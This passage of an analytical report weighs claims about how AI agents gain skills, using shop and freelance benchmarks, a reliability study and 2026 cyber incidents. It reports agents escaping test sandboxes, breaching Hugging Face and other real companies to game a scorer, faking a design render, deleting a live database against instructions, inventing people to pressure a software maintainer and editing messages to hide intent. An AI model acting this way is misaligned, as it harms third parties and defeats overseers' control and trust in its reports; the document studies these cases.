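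Some weaknesses remained. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. After a report of theft, the shopkeeper offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee persuaded it, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and it eventually announced that a human employee had won the post. Wall Street Journal reporters also found ways to get free goods when Anthropic let them test the shopkeeper.

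Most of these failures involved people who were trying to trick the agent. Andon Labs had a simulated version of the business, but Anthropic says simulations "only get you so far" and that real customers produced situations nobody had expected. This supports Claim 2 for tasks that involve dealing with people. But Anthropic suspects many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend instead of a business. If that is right, the agent's bad bargains don't show that it lacked the knowledge to bargain well. A model trained to drive a hard bargain, or to cheat, might behave quite differently with the same knowledge.

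### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a wider range of work than running a single shop. Its 240 projects, which freelancers had already completed for clients, include architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took 11.5 hours of human work and cost $200. The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

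The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in 2025. The table shows the leading results as of July 2026.

| Model | Projects at professional standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |

Early agents failed in fairly basic ways. Reviewers found poor quality in 46% of the failed projects and missing or unfinished parts in 36%. In about 15%, the files contradicted one another. For example, a house's design might differ from one view to the next. Some projects had several of these faults.

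The agents could not learn from one commission to the next, so on-the-job experience does not explain the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. Newer models explain some of it, but the test conditions had also improved. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents could now use a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs. They also had larger budgets: Fable 5 had $150 per project, compared with $30 in the original tests. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second was satisfied or the budget ran out. The new models may also have learned from records of how people used earlier ones.

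The index leaves out jobs that require direct contact with a client or take a long time to evaluate. Narayanan would expect learning on the job to matter most in those jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. AI could easily score lower on messier work.

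The human reviewers were hard to replace. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge that matched the human scores on earlier models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't rendered from that model. To detect this, a reviewer had to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it. This makes it harder for AI to learn such work from constructed practice, because reinforcement learning with a judge like this one would reward fakes like this. Coding tasks with automatic tests largely avoid the problem.

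### Capability and reliability

A 15.8% success rate is far too low for a business that wants to hand over its work to an agent, even though some of the successful projects would have taken a person days. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap between what an agent can do and what it does reliably.

They borrow four questions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? Does it still work when a tool fails or a customer words a request differently? Can it tell when it is likely to be wrong? How bad are its failures? An average score doesn't measure any of these. For example, two agents may each succeed 60% of the time. If one always succeeds on the same 60 tasks in a hundred, its owner can give the remaining 40 to a person. If the second agent fails at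 random, somebody has to check all its work.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two sets of tasks. Over 18 months of new releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. They also mention damaging failures outside the laboratory, such as when a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 despite instructions not to make such changes.

This supports Narayanan's view that useful automation will arrive more slowly than test scores suggest. The study measured reliability without testing ways to improve it, so it doesn't show that only long use can close the gap. It also covered natural variation and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks on the agent.

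### When an attacker can try again

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding every time is p^k. An attacker may need only one success, while a business often needs the agent to succeed nearly every time.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
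|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | practically zero |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 12% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 82% |

An agent with a 10% success rate is useless for processing insurance claims, but an attacker who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. If each attempt costs $50, all 20 cost $1,000. A more reliable agent would save the attacker money without changing much about what the attacker can do.

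The attempts have to be independent, however. Suppose the agent can always break into 10% of computers and never into the other 90%. Its average success rate is still 10%, but 20 attempts on one computer are no better than one. To get back to an 88% chance of success, the attacker would have to try 20 different computers. That works for a criminal who wants money from anyone, but a spy who wants one ministry's files needs an agent that can break into that particular target.

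Retries also run out when defenders notice them. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each failure has some chance d of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. With no other limit on the number of attempts, the chance of eventual success is

0.1 / [1 − 0.9 × (1 − d)].

The attacker still succeeds 53% of the time if the defender notices one failure in ten, but only 18% of the time if the defender notices half of them. Good monitoring therefore makes an unreliable agent much less dangerous, but a fully reliable agent would succeed on the first attempt, leaving no failures to notice.

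Some harmful acts can be attempted only once or a few times. A fraudster who has spent months gaining someone's trust cannot start again with the same person after a clumsy request for money. A physical attack may use up materials that are hard to replace or lead to an arrest. An AI system that tried to escape its developer's control might also get only one chance, if the developer noticed and shut it down. In these cases an attacker has nearly as much reason as a careful company to want proof in advance that the system works, so the reliability gap gives some protection. It gives little protection against an attacker who can rehearse privately on a copy of the target, because failures in rehearsal alert nobody.

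Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In a May 2026 essay, they write that their argument about jobs depends on how slowly organisations adopt AI, and that attackers don't have to go through that process. Their case against catastrophic misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how much society invests in its defences. They also say that testing models before release could help if it gives defenders more time to prepare. Their view of misuse therefore doesn't depend on AI needing long use in the real world to learn, as self-driving cars did.

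## Cyber tests and incidents of 2026

Claim 4 is easiest to test in computer security, because an agent can both practise an attack and carry it out entirely on computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones for this purpose. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the 32-step attack, in which the agent has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move between computers until it can copy sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

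*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same 10-million-token budget, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single attempt reached step 22 of 32, but those 22 steps cover only about 6 of the 14 hours of work that the researchers estimated at the time for the whole attack.

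Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

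Ten attempts is a small sample, and two equally good models would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. AISI points out that a later version of the same model can be noticeably more capable, so people who watch only for new releases may miss the improvement.

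The simulated network is much easier to attack than a well-defended one. The agent starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Nobody is watching for intruders, there is no defensive software, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, an agent that now finishes 60% of its attempts would finish only about 12%. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside, but AISI can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

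AISI staff also spent two weeks using models to look for faults in a defended system, a test copy of AISI's own research platform. AISI reports that they found several real faults, including a mistake in the cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because staff directed the work, it shows that models can help find weaknesses in a defended system, but not that an agent could break into one unnoticed.

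### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account in August, in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure everything the models could do. Most of the attack came from agents running a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with safeguards.

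On 8 July some agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 10 July an agent found publicly visible login details for Hugging Face accounts online and shared them with the others. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

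The agents ran commands on 41 servers, according to OpenAI. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 separate actions, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

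Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automatic scorer for their test, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the METR investigators who could read the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face had inferred that they wanted to steal the answers. Greenblatt reports that the agents had worked out a general way to cheat within four hours and could already produce the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

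The test's difficulty also contributed. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, after the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal systems, where they gained administrator access to a group of research computers. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

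The known harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's passwords and keys. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, but it had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials.

OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators used AI agents to read most of the very long transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The findings about motives are therefore less certain than the break-in itself, which is supported by stolen credentials that OpenAI and Hugging Face had each found before they compared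 their findings.

### Two months of unnoticed practice

The months before the attack are as important as the attack itself for understanding how AI learns dangerous skills. On 8 May an agent in a training run got a task it could not complete without the internet, and tried to break through the restriction. It failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded. Agents in training had also begun leaving messages for one another. Some shortcuts of this kind earned rewards. OpenAI later found that agents increasingly probed and tampered with their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the research model. It thinks this may have contributed to the July attack.

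OpenAI also reports that it missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June staff investigated an alarm, traced it to ExploitGym and decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July the agents overloaded and crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, a day before the agents escaped again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes agents escaping from their test environments before the breach.

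This is hard to reconcile with Claim 3, which requires the learning to be long and visible. Only two months passed between the first known attempt and the attack on Hugging Face. The practice took place inside the company, and even the managers responsible for security did not understand its significance. Outsiders learned of it in August.

The case fits Claim 2 somewhat better. The agents' practice took place partly in the real world, because they were probing OpenAI's real equipment and had some access to the real internet. Someone who thinks simulations cannot replace the real world could say that this contact provided what simulations lack. OpenAI doesn't know how much the agents gained from it. But even if the agents needed this contact, they got it before release and without anyone planning it.

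### Three more companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without access to the internet, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected to it.

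In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model tried several ways to set up the account it needed before one worked. The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application.

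The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. The models had used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, so these cases provide little evidence about well-defended targets. The six runs also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Anthropic has not said how many of the 141,006 runs came into contact with a real system.

The cases are still good evidence about Claim 2. For most of each run, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise, and the methods they used for the exercise worked on those systems. Engineers try to achieve this kind of transfer from simulation to reality with robots. Here it happened by accident and seems to have needed very little adjustment.

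The models differed more in when they stopped. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but continued. Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. The internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic thinks newer models may behave better but warns against concluding much from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

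### Tests on the live internet

AISI gave agents internet access in July so that its tests would reflect what a human attacker could do. It ran a simulated attack 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

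In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and invented several people to pressure one of them. The maintainer refused the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

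AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and shut everything down within about an hour. Its investigation found that no harm resulted. But AISI says that several cases came close to causing harm, and that people's caution prevented it rather than a technical barrier.

The maintainer's refusal fits what the earlier experiments suggest about dealing with people. An AI can out-argue a debater when the listener has agreed to a conversation, but this agent had to win the trust of someone with reason to be suspicious. It may have lacked a skill that text and coding practice teach poorly. But one refusal is weak evidence, because another maintainer might have accepted the code, and human attackers also fail to win maintainers' trust.

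### What the incidents say about the claims

None of these cases refutes Claim 1. All the models had learned from practice as well as text, and they came after widely used models whose records may have helped to train them. The incidents do not show what a model could do after training on text alone.

They are much stronger evidence against Claim 4. OpenAI's research model and Anthropic's internal research model both broke into real companies, though neither had ever been on the market. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are less clear examples because each is a commercial product. AISI's tests, for instance, took place after Anthropic had released Mythos 5. But the tested versions lacked some of the safeguards that customers get, so these cases still show what the models could do without those safeguards.

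A defender of Claim 4 could reply that nobody suffered severe harm. Hugging Face kept running, AISI found no damage, and one of Anthropic's models stopped on its own. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports a similar argument from people who think the alarm about Mythos is exaggerated. They point out that GPT-5.5 performs as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

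This reply is partly right, because the incidents do not show that an agent could shut down a power grid or break into a well-guarded ministry. But in the Hugging Face case, the harm was limited largely because the agents weren't trying to cause any. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was looking for information about a test. A criminal with the same access could have deleted or sold the company's data, or demanded money for it. The agents also changed one of the company's private code collections, although nothing they wrote reached the public.

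Containment is also only partly reassuring. Hugging Face removed the intruders, but OpenAI didn't know that its agents were involved until a week after the attack ended. According to METR, activity fell off when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why the runs ended then.

Safeguards are a better reason to think released models are safe. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into other systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. The monitoring system OpenAI had by August would also have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. A model that is dangerous in the laboratory may therefore be fairly safe when released. But this does not support the bicycle argument, because the model would still have the dangerous skill and its safeguards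 would be what made it safe.

Safeguards also protect less when anyone can download a model's parameters and run it without them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that in AISI's tests, the leading open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed models on the simulated company network. One of them, GLM-5.2, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 and cost roughly $46 per attempt of 100 million tokens. By then, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could nearly complete the whole attack. AISI cautions that this gap does not predict whether open-weight models will catch up with the most recent advances.

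The amount of computing also matters. OpenAI gave some of its agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy, and the agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the others. Few criminals could run 1,200 such agents for several days. The other companies' incidents required much less computing. In two of Anthropic's three cases, one run was enough to break into an organisation.

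Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the attack on Hugging Face was far more serious than the harm suggests. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, it feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This is a personal forecast, and the July agents did not attempt anything like it. They tried to falsify their own records and succeeded on a small scale, but their aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not the staff. Still, the incident resembles the case she put to Narayanan in 2025, in which a company develops a capable system internally before the public has any experience of it.

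### METR's argument about danger before release

Well before any of these incidents, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a powerful model can endanger the public before its release, while the company is developing it and using it internally. METR recommended less emphasis on testing just before release and more on forecasting what a model will be able to do, monitoring its use inside the company and protecting it from theft. It said a company should at least test a model for dangerous capabilities before many of its staff begin using it.

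The incidents of 2026 support this argument but also show a problem with its main recommendation. Only a few people at OpenAI used the research model, so OpenAI was testing it at roughly the stage METR recommends, and the agents broke out during the test. Earlier tests therefore need stronger containment than companies had in July, because the tester does not yet know what the model can do. Anthropic says test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system that runs its models. AISI has started to build monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and its staff must now justify giving an agent internet access.
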